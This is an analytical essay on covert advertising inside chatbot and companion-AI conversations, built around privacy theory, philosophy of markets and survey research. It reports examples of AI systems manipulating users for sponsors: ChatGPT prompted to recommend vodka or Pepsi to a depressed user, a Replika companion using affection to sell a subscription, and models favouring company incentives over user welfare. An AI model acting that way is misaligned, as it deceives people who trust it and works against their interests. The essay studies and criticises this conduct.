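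Ben's trust is reasonable, since investigating every recommendation from a friend would be exhausting and rather insulting. Manipulation, as defined, involves exploiting weaknesses. Susser and colleagues mostly illustrate these with insecurities and errors of reasoning, so the definition covers Ben only if reasonable trust also counts as something a manipulator can exploit. It should count, because people who rely on each other are vulnerable to each other, however sensible the reliance.

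Ana breaks the contextual norm that friends give advice for each other's sake, but that norm isn't about the flow of information about Ben. Contextual integrity might still cover her case, since some norms require information to flow. Perhaps friends have to tell each other when someone is paying them. Ana would then be both the subject and the sender of the information, and withholding it would be a breach. This argument doesn't work for a chatbot, because the contract between its maker and a mattress company isn't personal information about anyone. The theory therefore has no informational norm that requires the maker to disclose it.

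Commercial messages in personal communication can be adjacent or embedded. An adjacent advertisement appears beside or between personal messages and is visibly separate from them, so readers can treat it with their usual suspicion. An embedded advertisement is part of the conversation and in the voice of a participant, so it benefits from any trust readers have in that participant.

How much people trust chatbots is less certain. The security expert Bruce Schneier predicts in *AI and Trust* that people will think of AI systems as friends when they are really services, and that companies will take advantage of the confusion. ScheerPost's *The Next Dark Pattern* (2026) reports that Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI over its decision to run advertisements in ChatGPT, has written that people confided in it partly because they thought it had "no ulterior agenda." Both claims are informed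 opinions rather than measurements. If users think of a chatbot as a shop assistant, they will be wary, and an advertiser who speaks through it will gain much less.

### Is personalization the problem?

Holmen (2023), in *Is it getting too personal?*, disputes the view, common among critics of online advertising, that personalization is to blame for the threat to autonomy. He compares two retailers trying to sell more of a bread maker. One emails an advertisement to random addresses. The other uses data about people's browsing and demographics to choose likely buyers, and also shows them the bread maker more prominently on its website. Holmen argues that the second retailer threatens autonomy no more than the first.

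One objection to the second retailer is that it predicts what people want without their consent. Holmen compares it to a shoe shop employee who has often seen a customer buy laced shoes and so offers laces with a new pair. The employee also predicts what the customer wants without consent, and nobody should mind. Another objection is that personalized advertisements narrow people's options. Holmen answers that an advertisement for one shampoo doesn't stop anyone from buying another, and people may learn from it about a brand they didn't know.

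The objection about biases is more serious. A shop can exploit anchoring, the tendency to judge a price against the first one seen, by always showing an expensive bread maker before the ordinary one. Holmen points out that this works the same way on random customers as on selected ones. The legal scholar Ryan Calo fears that companies will learn when each person is least rational and so exploit far more people. Holmen agrees that more violations would be worse, but thinks it is not yet clear whether companies can do this effectively.

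Holmen's argument is persuasive about personalization, but it doesn't extend to messages that conceal their commercial purpose. He assumes that personalized and generic advertisements are equally likely to be deceptive, which is a fair way to isolate the effect of personalization but leaves concealment out of the comparison. An advertisement can be highly personalized and still be labeled. Ana's recommendation is generic, since she gives it to all her friends, so if it threatens Ben's autonomy, the reason must be that she hides the payment.

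Personalization can still help disguise a commercial message. In one of Erickson's examples, ChatGPT gives a user advice about mental wellness and mentions the user's favorite soft drink, Pepsi. Friends know each other's tastes, so the detail makes the suggestion sound like a friend's. Holmen could reply, it seems rightly, that the threat to autonomy comes from the concealment and that the detail only makes the concealment more effective.

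Holmen sets privacy aside, and his shoe shop example depends on this. The employee learned the customer's taste by selling shoes and used that knowledge to sell laces. If the employee had learned it by reading the customer's letters to a friend, the same offer would be disturbing. Selecting a labeled advertisement by reading private messages may therefore violate privacy without threatening autonomy any more than a generic advertisement does. Ana may threaten autonomy without violating privacy. Many embedded advertisements in a companion chatbot would do both, and the two complaints are easy to confuse.

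### The fake friend dilemma

Erickson's 2025 paper named the "fake friend dilemma," in which a user thinks that a conversational system is working in their interest when it is really serving other goals. To illustrate it, Erickson prompted ChatGPT to insert products into replies to a fictional user with symptoms of depression. One reply recommended a refreshing Pepsi, another the antidepressant Lexapro, and a third Grey Goose vodka for a quick boost. Erickson says the prompts were written to produce these replies, so the examples are thought experiments and not evidence of how the service behaved.

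Vodka could make the user's depression worse, Lexapro might relieve it, and a Pepsi would probably make little difference, but the autonomy argument applies to all three because in each case the user can't take the sponsor's interest into account. By this argument, the Lexapro reply is troubling even if the drug would help, because what looks like medical advice may be a disguised advertisement. Erickson contrasts these replies with a banner for Serta mattresses below an ordinary answer, which readers could recognize as an ad even without a label and would mostly find annoying.

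Erickson (2026), in *The Fake Friend Dilemma*, extends the idea to AI agents that appear supportive while pursuing goals misaligned with the user's. The harms it covers include covert advertising, political propaganda, behavioral nudging and surveillance. Erickson treats trust as a vehicle for unequal power, which fits companion chatbots well because the company decides how to use the user's trust.

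Warmth makes the inequality worse. A human friend's warmth takes time and attention, so years of it are some evidence that the friend cares. But *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a conversational system can produce warmth and apparent empathy whether or not it has shown any competence. Its warmth is equally poor evidence of whose interests it serves.

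Misaligned goals are too common, however, to explain the harm alone. Every business wants its customers' money, and a companion chatbot without advertisements may still earn more if a lonely user stays lonely and keeps subscribing. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) offers a more precise test, using the example of an AI agent that nudges someone to stand up. If the person's vital signs suggest a health risk, the nudge may serve their interests, but if the aim is mainly to satisfy an insurer's requirements, the same nudge may be exploitative. The test also depends on what the person understands and whether the choice remains theirs. A sponsor's interest may be harmless if it never affects the advice. Developers can't assume it will have no effect, since most of the models tested in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* put a company's incentives before the user's welfare in many situations.

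### Influence that nobody can point to

The obvious remedy for hidden influence is to reveal it. Revealing it is fairly easy when a chatbot names a sponsored product, because the company can label the sentence. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, argue that it becomes much harder when the payment affects how the system generates its replies. They distinguish four tiers of influence:

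- product advertising, where a reply names a particular product;
- content framing, where it favors a type of product or a way of seeing a problem, such as blaming tiredness on a lack of vitamins;
- behavioral redirection, where it steers the user toward a link, a follow-up question or a booking service;
- preference shaping, where repeated conversations gradually change what the user wants.

They define commercial influence as the difference that an intervention makes to the chance that the system recommends a product or the user selects it. With x for the product, u for the user's preferences, c for the situation and π for the intervention, the influence is:

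P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

The first term is the chance with the intervention, and the second is the chance without it. Suppose a treadmill maker pays an assistant's developer to have the assistant suggest treadmills more often to people who want to get fit. The payment raises the share of replies that suggest one from 20% to 50%. For simplicity, assume that everyone who gets the suggestion buys a treadmill, nobody else does, and 60% of buyers choose this maker's. The chance that a user buys from the maker then rises from 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so the influence is 0.18, even if no reply mentions the maker.

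If the payment only adds suggestions, it causes three in five of the replies that suggest a treadmill. The other two in five would have suggested one anyway, and a reader can't tell which kind they have received. The replies contain no sponsored phrase to label, and a general notice that sponsors may influence replies, though true, would leave users to distrust either all of the advice or none of it. In one experiment that Qiu and Mei cite, about half of users failed to detect the advertising even when a reply named the product. Users who do detect it still don't know what the assistant would have recommended otherwise.

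Auditors face a similar problem because they need to know how the system would reply without the payment. Replies vary at random and with small changes in a question's wording, and a model may favor treadmills for reasons unrelated to money. If a system writes its reply from documents it retrieves, a sponsor may have influenced the choice of documents, but outside auditors usually can't see how the system ranked them. An agent that books travel may consult only one company's service, so the user never sees the alternatives.

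Qiu and Mei do not claim that chatbot companies are already selling such influence. In May 2026 they found that major systems with advertisements generally labeled them and kept them visibly separate from the replies, and they knew of no publicly documented system with an open auction for inserting sponsored content into the generated text. They also accept that some commercial influence helps users, for instance by showing them a relevant product. Their evidence for the less visible tiers comes largely from experiments showing that such influence is feasible, and they say direct evidence of commercial preference shaping in deployed systems is limited.

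Detection is also hard mainly for users and outside auditors. A developer that accepts money to favor treadmills knows about the agreement, so a regulator could look for it in contracts and accounts instead of in the replies. That wouldn't catch sellers who plant material on web pages to influence a chatbot without its developer's knowledge, but it would cover the secret bargain that most resembles Ana's. As a simpler precaution, Erickson suggests that a company that can't technically distinguish advertising from the rest of a reply may have reason to keep advertising out of replies and sell separate banners instead.

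## The argument against advertising in friendship and care

Some advertisements in personal conversations are wrong because they manipulate people, but a person could object to a sales pitch during a heart-to-heart even if it manipulated nobody. Figueroa (2026) defends this broader objection for companion chatbots in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*. He presents it as an application of contextual integrity, so his article is a good test of how widely the theory applies.

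### Care, commerce and the medium

Figueroa begins by saying that people come to a companion for reassurance, company or approval, and talk to it as they would to someone who cares about them. They may do this even when they know it is a program. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, and Figueroa recalls that his secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it, even though she knew it was a computer program.

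People don't bring these expectations to every chatbot. A travel company may monitor customers' conversations with its flight-booking chatbot to check that the answers are accurate, and some commercial steering seems natural there too. Figueroa thinks the same practices clash with what people expect when they confide in a companion chatbot, even if the technology is identical.

An embedded advertisement brings the purposes of a market into such a conversation. In Figueroa's examples, someone who mentions stress gets a prompt for a mindfulness app, and someone talking to a ghostbot, a chatbot that imitates a dead person, gets a nudge to buy things that evoke the deceased. The companion's tone and apparent concern, which normally signal to people that they can trust it and open up, now also help to sell products.

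Figueroa claims that this causes two kinds of damage. Users lose money, usually through purchases that each look trivial but add up over time. The practice also damages the medium, by which he means this whole way of talking. He doesn't explain in detail how, but the argument from medical trust suggests a mechanism. If people learn that companions take money for recommendations, they have reason to doubt any kind word that leads toward a product, even from companions that carry no advertising. The damage would then extend to people who never bought anything.

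This mechanism works only if users suspect that payments are being made. Otherwise, they go on trusting their companions as before. Figueroa would presumably say that secret payments still corrupt the medium, because the conversation serves a purpose that its user doesn't know about. But that is an objection to deception, and it would be just as strong if companion conversations had no special norms.

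His starting point, that users expect care and not commerce, is a factual claim, and he supports it mainly with his own earlier article on ghostbots and a working paper on loneliness. He also concedes that companion chatbots had not fully adopted conversational advertising when he wrote, so he is mostly arguing about a practice that might develop.

His closest real case comes from Claire Boine, who wrote in 2023 about trying the companion app Replika. Three minutes after she downloaded the app, and after sixteen messages, the chatbot told her that it missed her and offered to send a selfie. The app then showed a blurred, sexually suggestive picture and invited her to pay for a subscription to see it clearly. Boine had set the app to friendship mode, which should have excluded such content. She suspected the app was designed to arouse users by surprise so that they would subscribe.

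This is one researcher's experience and can't show how often such things happen. It also differs from the advertising that worries Figueroa most, because Replika was selling its own subscription and the request for money was obvious. But the episode does illustrate a company using a companion's affection as a sales technique.

### What Nissenbaum's text supports

Figueroa relies on Nissenbaum throughout, but some of what he attributes to her goes beyond what she wrote. He describes her theory as being about appropriate flows of "information and communication," but her 2019 article, which he cites, defines privacy by the flow of personal information alone. If the theory also covered communication, any remark that is out of place in a conversation could count as a violation. He also writes that her theory explains harms to autonomy, as well as privacy, as the result of broken norms, but she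 treats autonomy only as a value to weigh in the evaluation.

His reading of the Replika episode has a similar problem. He writes that the tactic violated norms about the flow of information, but the chatbot's message revealed nothing about Boine to anyone, and nothing in his account suggests that the app sent it because of what she had written.

Figueroa cites page 247 of the 2019 article to support the claim that friendship has its own expectations about who may collect information and why. The claim fits what Nissenbaum says earlier in the article. On page 247, however, she says that new technology can make it impossible to locate the established norms for an information flow, which complicates the argument that advertisements break the norms of companion conversations. On the same page, she briefly objects to targeted advertising because firms profile people from their online behavior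 to their detriment, the practice discriminates by gender and race, and it may reduce people's trust in online commerce. None of these objections concerns messages that appear in the wrong place.

Figueroa has a stronger case when he quotes her remark that roles, activities and purposes "constitute a context." She wrote it to warn readers against thinking of contexts as places, but it still supports his idea that a conversation becomes something different when its purpose changes. It doesn't follow that the change violates anyone's privacy.

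### A confidence and a face cream

Figueroa imagines a companion that answers a user's low self-esteem with sympathy and then recommends a beauty product. Suppose, for example, that Clara tells her companion she hates her face and has stopped seeing people. The companion says it is sorry, that she deserves to feel good about herself, and that a certain face cream has helped many people with their skin. Everything it says about the cream is true, and a cosmetics company pays the companion's maker for the recommendation.

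| Parameter | Clara confides in the companion | The maker uses the confidence to choose an advertisement | The companion recommends the cream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Clara | Clara | Nobody, since the message is about a cream |
| Sender | Clara | The companion service | The companion service |
| Recipient | The companion service | The maker's advertising business | Clara |
| Type of information | Low self-esteem | Low self-esteem | The qualities of a product |
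| Transmission principle | In confidence, for support | For payment | For payment |

If Clara expects what Figueroa thinks users expect, she conforms to the norm when she shares something in confidence. The maker departs from that norm when it uses what she shared to sell advertising, because this changes both the recipient and the transmission principle.

The maker might reply that only a program reads the messages. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan et al., 2025) distinguishes weak access, in which another party acquires personal information, from strong access, in which someone also perceives or understands it. Software that matches advertisements to messages probably has only weak access. Weak access can still have consequences, as when an algorithm turns down a mortgage application without human involvement. Clara may not mind a program processing her words as much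 as a person reading them, but she has still become a sales prospect because she feels ugly.

The recommendation itself doesn't fit the framework. Informational norms govern information about people, whereas an advertisement is information a company sends to a person about a product, in this case a cream. An analyst could answer that the message implies that Clara's skin needs help, but that information would be going back to Clara, who supplied it.

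Information about Clara may also reach the advertiser in a less obvious way. If the cosmetics company asked to reach users who sound insecure, and Clara clicks on a link to the cream, the company learns that she is probably insecure about her looks. Nissenbaum discusses a similar case in which the retailer Target worked out from shopping records which of its customers were pregnant. She argues that a firm's right to hold the records doesn't settle what it may infer from them or where the inference may go. So Clara has a complaint even if she never mentioned her self-esteem and the service inferred her insecurity from remarks about mirrors and missed parties.

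### Four acts in one message

The maker does four things to Clara at once. It reads what she said in confidence to choose the product, inserts a commercial message into the conversation, hides that the message is paid for, and speaks in the companion's voice. We can leave out one act at a time to see which ones contextual integrity already covers.

| Act left out | What happens instead | Does it still breach an informational norm? |
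| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the confidence | The companion recommends the same cream to every user. | No |
| Inserting the message | The recommendation comes the next day, in an email signed by the companion. | Yes |
| Hiding the payment | The companion adds that the cosmetics company pays for the recommendation. | Yes |
| Speaking in the companion's voice | An unlabeled box beside the chat recommends the cream. | Yes |

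The theory's answer changes only when the maker stops reading what the user confides, so the theory covers that reading and none of the maker's other acts. Hiding the reading can matter indirectly, since a user who doesn't know that the service reads messages for advertisers can't have agreed to it. But a company could disclose that it reads every message to choose advertisements and still not disclose which recommendations are paid for.

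The version in which every user gets the same recommendation is in some ways the most revealing. Clara has just described how she feels about her face, so she will naturally think the companion suggested the cream with her in mind. The maker has used nothing she said and, judged by the five parameters, has done nothing wrong. Yet the recommendation is a pure case of an embedded advertisement, which is effective because it draws on her trust in the companion.

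Unlike the generic recommendation, the unlabeled box borrows little of the companion's warmth, and Clara may ignore it. But it shows that the maker has given its advertising business what she told the companion in confidence. An analyst who wanted to protect only Clara's privacy would therefore have to prefer the generic recommendation. That seems right as a judgment about privacy, and it shows that much of Figueroa's complaint is about something else.

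### A human friend on commission

Suppose instead that Clara confides in Ana, the woman who took the mattress company's money, and that Ana now secretly works for the cosmetics company. Ana has to listen to Clara to be a useful friend, and a good friend would consider what Clara told her before suggesting anything. If Ana tells the company about Clara's troubles, she breaches Clara's confidence in the ordinary way. If she keeps them to herself, the information goes no further than Clara intended, although Ana now uses it partly for her own profit.

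Ana's fault is mainly that she was paid for the recommendation and didn't say so. Recommending a face cream isn't wrong in itself, since friends do it all the time, and it isn't odd for her to speak in her own voice. As in the mattress case, contextual integrity might apply to a human friend's silence about the payment, but not to the silence of a companion's maker.

The two cases also differ in what the money can corrupt. Ana may have cared about Clara, and the commission gives her a reason to care less about whether the cream will help, but a companion may never have cared about anyone. Figueroa sets aside whether users really get what they are looking for, but he needs to answer that question, because an advertisement can't corrupt care that was never there. He could say that a companion cares only in the sense that its maker designs the replies for the user's benefit, which a sponsor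 can certainly corrupt. The wrong to Clara would then depend on what the maker led her to believe about whom the replies were for, and it wouldn't require the companion to have feelings.

### Wider norms or a sixth parameter

A wider class of norms could cover the other three acts. Nissenbaum uses "contextual norm" for any norm about how people behave in a context, and norms about information are only some of these. "Don't turn a friend's distress into a sale" is a contextual norm even though it isn't about the flow of information. Elizabeth O'Neill's *Contextual Integrity as a General Conceptual Tool for Evaluating Technological Change* extends the theory beyond privacy and supplies a method for such cases. Under that method, the generic recommendation could count as a prima facie violation, as Figueroa's argument requires.

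Contextual integrity is less precise when applied to conduct in general. With its five parameters, analysts must state exactly which information flow a norm allows, but the theory has no comparable parameters for conduct. Someone might hold that friends should never sell to each other, that they should never do so secretly, or that they should never do so when one of them is upset. Only the first norm forbids a companion from openly mentioning its sponsor to a cheerful user, and the theory offers no template for deciding which norm people actually hold.

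The wider norm also explains less than it seems to about why a breach is wrong. An analyst evaluating a breach must say how it damages the ends of friendship. Van de Poel notes that O'Neill counts all of a person's evaluative attitudes as ends, and he suspects that this notion is too broad and vague to support normative judgments. In Clara's case, an analyst would probably say that the recommendation damages trust because it deceives her, or because a profit motive doesn't belong in a conversation about her self-esteem. The norm then describes people's objections, but the reasons for them come from views about deception or markets.

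Anupam Datta's proposed "use" parameter is a more modest change. The norm would then let what Clara confides go to the companion service, in confidence, for use in replying to her. When the maker uses it to choose an advertisement, only the use has changed, and the analyst no longer has to treat the maker's advertising business as a separate recipient.

That helps when one firm runs both the companion and the advertising. The parameter could also cover some pitches in the companion's voice, for instance if the service used its knowledge of Clara's loneliness to decide how affectionate they should sound. But privacy would no longer depend only on information flow, and analysts would have to find out what companies do internally, which is harder to observe than a transfer between them. The parameter would still not cover the generic recommendation, which uses nothing about Clara. It might not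 cover the selfie that Replika offered Boine either, if every new user gets the same offer.

### Intrusion

Some theories of privacy cover more than information. Daniel Solove's *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006) sorts privacy problems into four groups, three of which concern the collection, processing and spread of information. The fourth, invasion, includes intrusion, which means disturbing someone's solitude or peace. Solove's examples include junk mail, spam and telemarketing, which take up people's time and attention whether or not the sender knows anything about them.

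The concept of intrusion fits the act of inserting a message into a conversation. An insurance banner that appears while Clara is describing her worst week intrudes on her, even if every user in the country sees the same one. Intrusion also describes Boine's experience better than a broken informational norm does, since she had asked for friendship and got an unsolicited sexual picture with a price.

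The category of intrusion is less suited to embedded advertisements. Clara doesn't feel disturbed by the companion's sympathetic suggestion, and she may be grateful for it. Better disguised advertisements intrude less, so if intrusion were the measure, the clumsy banner would be a more serious wrong than the disguised recommendation. The cream recommendation could be called a hidden intrusion because Clara would resent it if she knew about the payment, but it would then be wrong because the payment is hidden, not because it interrupts her.

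Register and colleagues limit their framework to information and set aside two other kinds of privacy, which don't help much either. Locational privacy concerns places such as the home. Decisional privacy is freedom from interference in personal matters, such as the choice of whom to marry. Buying a face cream is hardly that kind of decision, but a companion that steered a lonely user away from a human partner to keep a subscriber might interfere with one that is.

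### What markets should not reach

Suppose now that the companion recommends the cream to everyone and tells Clara clearly, before she buys anything, that the cosmetics company pays for the recommendation. The companion's maker has neither used what she confided nor hidden its financial interest. In his abstract, Figueroa objects only to undisclosed promotions, but by the end of the article he wants all advertising kept out of the dialogue. To defend the stronger position, he needs an argument about where selling belongs, and two philosophers offer one that doesn't rely on Walzer's theory of separate spheres.

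In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson argues that people value different goods in different ways. They merely use some goods, while others call for respect or love, and market norms suit only the goods that are merely used. Under those norms, sellers treat customers impersonally and respond to what they want, whatever their reasons for wanting it. Friends, by contrast, respond to each other as particular people and for the sake of what they share.

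In Clara's case, a seller can take her wish for better skin at face value, but a friend would wonder whether her skin was really the trouble and might suggest dinner. The sponsor's payment determines the companion's answer in advance, even if the payment is disclosed. Anderson's account therefore explains what is wrong with inserting the message and with speaking in the companion's voice, even when the maker discloses both.

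Michael Sandel's *What Money Can't Buy* (2012) makes a related argument about corruption. Sandel observes that a hired friend isn't the same as a real one, because the money destroys what the buyer wanted. Other goods, such as a moving wedding toast that the best man bought online, survive a sale but lose some of their worth. Sandel applies the idea to advertising on Channel One, a television news program with commercials, which American schools showed in class in return for free equipment. He thinks advertising would be out of place in the classroom even if sponsors supplied excellent, unbiased material, because it encourages people to satisfy their desires, while education should teach them to examine those desires.

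Advertising in the classroom closely parallels advertising by the companion. Nobody deceives the pupils about the commercials or takes information from them. If Sandel is right about schools, a similar argument might apply to a conversation in which someone tries to understand why she feels bad about herself.

Neither argument justifies keeping all commerce out of friendship. People buy cars from their friends and eat in their restaurants. If Clara knew that her friend sold cosmetics for a living, few people would mind the friend suggesting one of those products. The same suggestion in reply to "I hate my face" would seem callous, even though Clara knew the friend stood to profit. A limit on markets explains this reaction, which deception can't, but the limit depends on the moment and on whether profit has replaced concern for the other person. This claim is narrower than Figueroa's, and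 it might well allow a labeled recommendation in answer to a direct question about skin care.

### Was the companion a product all along?

An app's maker could reply that it is a mistake to treat a product as a friend. Clara downloaded the app from a company, may pay for it every month, and knows that the company wants to make money. On this view, the conversation was commercial from the start, so an advertisement can't bring commerce into it.

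Nissenbaum rejected the general form of this argument in 2011, in response to the claim that the internet was almost entirely commercial because private companies ran it and advertising paid for much of it. Drawing on Anderson, she answered that the source of the money doesn't determine which standards apply. Patients pay private hospitals and parents pay private schools, and both still expect more from them than the pursuit of profit. Her example from technology is Google. Before it carried advertising, its founders wrote that the goals of an advertising business don't always match those of good search. People can still hold a search engine to the standard of finding what they need, whoever pays for it.

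She adds that what companies call themselves helps set the standard for judging them. A firm that describes its service as a university, a church or a friendship network invites the public to judge it by the norms of that kind of institution. A company that advertises "a friend who is always there" likewise invites the public to judge it by the norms of friendship.

This reply shows that payment alone doesn't settle the matter, but it doesn't prove that the norms of friendship apply to a companion. A better comparison may be a therapist, whose patients knowingly pay. They would still object if the therapist took a commission from a cosmetics company for recommending its cream, because they are paying for attention to themselves and the commission would pay the therapist to attend to the company's sales. If the comparison holds, Clara's subscription gives her a further reason to complain about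 the sponsor.

The comparison also clarifies the Replika episode. A therapist may tell a patient what the next session costs, so a companion app may presumably ask for a subscription. But a therapist may not say "I miss you" and offer something intimate as a reward for paying.

If a company's description of its product sets the standard, the company can avoid part of this argument by marketing the product as sponsored entertainment with a friendly voice. Users who understood and believed that description would have less to complain about. But some of them would probably still confide in the product, as Weizenbaum's secretary did in a program that nobody had sold to her as a friend. Their complaint would then depend more on how the company could see they were using the product than on what it had promised them.

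### New technologies without settled norms

Companion chatbots may also be too new to have norms that an advertisement could break. *Do patients and research subjects have a right to receive their genomic raw data?* quotes Nissenbaum's earlier claim that no area of life lacks norms of information flow, but by 2019 she accepted that analysts might sometimes find no norms to compare a new flow with.

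Prégent turns this concession into a general objection. Socially disruptive technologies change the norms and values of the context they enter, as the contraceptive pill did. For a time afterward, the context has no settled norms. Prégent argues that analysts can use contextual integrity to assess such a technology only in retrospect, because when it arrives they have nothing to compare it with and no stable values to evaluate it by. She would also forbid them to borrow norms from a similar context, since Nissenbaum holds that norms get their authority from the particular context that shaped them. If companionship with chatbots is a new context, Figueroa can't simply apply the norms of friendship to it.

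An analyst who borrows norms still has to choose among them. Prégent points out that after the September 11 attacks, American libraries had both a professional rule of strict confidentiality and a law that gave the government access to borrowing records. Which one an analyst thought should prevail depended on the analyst's politics. An analyst of companions must similarly choose between the norms of friendship and those of television.

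In her 2011 essay, Nissenbaum answers this by starting with the purposes of an activity and working back to the norms that would serve them. Prégent replies that disruptive technologies change purposes too. This may be true of some technologies, but it is doubtful for companions, at least so far. Clara wants to be understood and perhaps to feel better, which is what people have long wanted from confiding in someone. Prégent also admits that she has no threshold for when a technology is disruptive enough to fall outside the theory, so her argument doesn't show that companions do.

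Van de Poel describes a milder problem that fits them better. Social media mix friendship, work and public debate, and he thinks some of their problems arise because people don't know which context's norms to apply. New norms may be necessary, and whether technologies should blur such boundaries at all is a further question. A companion that comforts people and sells to them in the same voice deliberately blurs the boundary between care and commerce.

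The objection weakens Figueroa's claim that embedded advertisements violate the expectations of companion conversations, because he hasn't shown that these expectations are settled. He could give up that claim and still argue about which norms should develop. Much of his article already reads as an argument of that kind, since he calls it an anticipatory critique and wants to act before business models become established.

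The complaint about hidden payment is easier to defend, because it doesn't depend on settled norms. If the maker led Clara to think that the companion was recommending the cream for her sake, it deceived her, even if hers was the first companion ever sold. A lack of norms also doesn't make advertising permissible. The advertising would still have to be evaluated, and the maker would have to explain how recommending a sponsored face cream helps someone who has stopped seeing people.

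## What surveys show about people's norms

Figueroa's argument against advertising in companion chatbots assumes that users expect care rather than commerce. Researchers can test this assumption by asking people what they accept. A general question such as "How worried are you about your privacy?" is little help, because it doesn't specify who would receive the information or on what terms. Someone who would let a specialist see their diagnosis but be furious if a marketer saw it could answer "very" or "not at all".

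### The factorial vignette survey

Researchers who use contextual integrity therefore often rely on the factorial vignette survey, in which each respondent rates many short scenarios built from one template. A computer fills each blank in the template at random from a fixed list. A vignette about a personal message might read:

> You told a friend in a message that you have been sleeping badly. The messaging service sold this information to a mattress company, which used it to advertise to you. The service did not tell you about the sale.

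The vignette specifies all five parameters. The subject is you, the sender is the messaging service, the recipient is a mattress company, the type of information is a sleep problem, and the transmission principle is a sale without notice. The next vignette might replace the mattress company with a sleep clinic, or the sale without notice with a sale you had agreed to. Respondents rate how appropriate the flow of information in each vignette is, for example from 0 (not at all) to 100 (entirely).

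Because the computer fills each blank independently, the vignettes with a mattress company resemble those with a sleep clinic in every other respect, on average. Any difference between their average ratings therefore estimates how much the recipient matters. Analysts usually estimate all the effects at once with an equation like this:

rating = b₀ + b₁(mattress company) + b₂(sale) + b₃(no notice) + personal tendency + error

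Each bracket equals 1 if the vignette has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. The number b₀ is the average rating of a baseline vignette with none of these features, and b₁ is how many points a mattress company adds to or subtracts from the rating. The personal tendency term allows for respondents who rate everything harshly or generously. Respondents never have to explain what drives their judgments, which they may not know.

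### Sensitive information and its recipients

Martin and Nissenbaum (2016), in *Measuring Privacy*, used vignettes to test two influential ways of measuring what people think about privacy. In one, which Pew has used, people say how sensitive they consider various kinds of information. The other is Alan Westin's division of the public into privacy "fundamentalists," "pragmatists" and the "unconcerned." Westin's division supports a policy of notice and choice, because it seems sensible to let people decide for themselves if they care about privacy to such different degrees.

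The study's 569 respondents rated how well each vignette met their privacy expectations. The vignettes differed in who received the information and how it was used. Ratings of sensitive information depended heavily on both, as contextual integrity predicts. An earlier abstract of the study also reports that respondents distinguished commercial uses from uses that belonged to the context.

Westin's three categories made relatively little difference. On average, even the "unconcerned" said the vignettes failed to meet their expectations, and people in all three categories had much the same view of what violates privacy. If so, the case for notice and choice is weaker, because it rests partly on the assumption that consumers differ more than this.

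Martin and Nissenbaum also use the results to answer skeptics who conclude that people don't care much about privacy because they complain about tracking in surveys and then sign up for loyalty cards. Someone who gives a shop their address for a delivery has accepted one flow of information, and may consistently object when the shop sells the address. This reply is convincing for such sales, but weaker where people know about the later use and accept it for a small discount.

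### Vignettes about chatbot conversations

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) showed 300 American ChatGPT users 30 vignettes each. In every vignette, an outside party received the respondent's chatbot conversations. The recipient was a big technology company, a hospital, a government agency, an insurance company, a charitable foundation, or university researchers in computer science or social science. The vignettes also varied the recipient's location, the purpose, the topic of the conversations, and three safeguards. There were 10,080 possible vignettes in all.

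Respondents rated each vignette for how appropriate the use was and how much it would concern them, both from 0 to 100. The average was 37.6 for appropriateness and 67.3 for concern. These are some of the estimated effects, in points:

| Feature of the vignette | Compared with | Appropriateness | Concern | Clearly more than chance? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody told the user about the collection | Someone asked for consent first | −4.2 | +2.4 | Yes |
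| Someone told the user but did not ask | Someone asked for consent first | −0.4 | +0.2 | No |
| Identifying details stayed in | Software removed them | −2.0 | +2.3 | Yes |
| The conversations were not anonymous | They were anonymous | −1.4 | +1.1 | Appropriateness only |
| The recipient was a big technology company | A hospital | +1.3 | +0.2 | No |
| The purpose was to personalize advertising | Improving users' experience with AI | −0.7 | +0.1 | No |

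Tran and colleagues conclude that people judge the sharing of chatbot conversations by the safeguards, not by who receives the conversations or why. But even the safeguards had little effect on ratings. Respondents would disapprove of sharing conversations with a hospital to improve users' experience either way, rating it about 41 if identifying details were removed and users were asked for consent first, and about 34 without these safeguards.

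Telling users about the collection raised respondents' ratings of the sharing almost as much as asking for consent did, so respondents seem to have objected more to secrecy than to the lack of a choice. This fits the view that concealment accounts for part of the harm of advertising. However, the vignettes described a request for consent but not the user's answer, and respondents who imagined refusing would have had no reason to rate the sharing higher.

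The vignettes included neither a promise from the recipient to keep the conversations confidential nor an offer of anything in exchange. Tran and colleagues asked about exchange separately. On a scale where 50 was neutral, respondents were somewhat willing to give chatbots access to their chat history for more personalized answers (62.9), but not their search history (34.9), email (16.6) or devices (21.4). Offering a premium subscription worth $200 a month changed these figures little. Respondents were close to neutral about letting a service use their chat history to improve product recommendations (46.9). So they didn't reject every commercial use of their conversations, though better recommendations also sound more appealing than sharing data with an advertiser.

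Of the respondents, 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. They ranked these conversations as more sensitive than emails but less sensitive than text messages and phone calls. About a quarter had used ChatGPT for mental health support, and a fifth had discussed personal relationships with it. But nearly all of them used it to look things up, so their answers may not hold for people who treat a chatbot as a friend.

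### Did the recipient really not matter?

Taken at face value, the chatbot survey is bad news for contextual integrity, which implies that a hospital and a technology company should get different ratings at least some of the time. The result is also hard to reconcile with the 2016 study. But an average effect near zero can conceal large differences, because the theory concerns combinations. Suppose, with invented figures, that people rated two recipients of two kinds of conversation like this:

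| Recipient | Health conversations | Legal conversations | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Law firm | 20 | 60 | 40 |

These people care a great deal about who gets what. But the hospital and the law firm have the same average, and so do the two topics, so an equation that adds up separate effects would show no effect of recipient or topic. Tran and colleagues used such an equation. They tested whether the effects of consent and location depended on a respondent's attitudes, but not whether the effect of the recipient depended on the topic or the purpose. They acknowledge that their methods can't isolate more complex flows without raising the risk of false findings.

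The list of recipients may also explain the result. In the physician case, the specialist is part of the patient's treatment. None of the seven recipients plays a similar role in a conversation with ChatGPT, and it would be strange for even a hospital to receive someone's job questions. If every flow breaks a norm, contextual integrity predicts uniformly low ratings.

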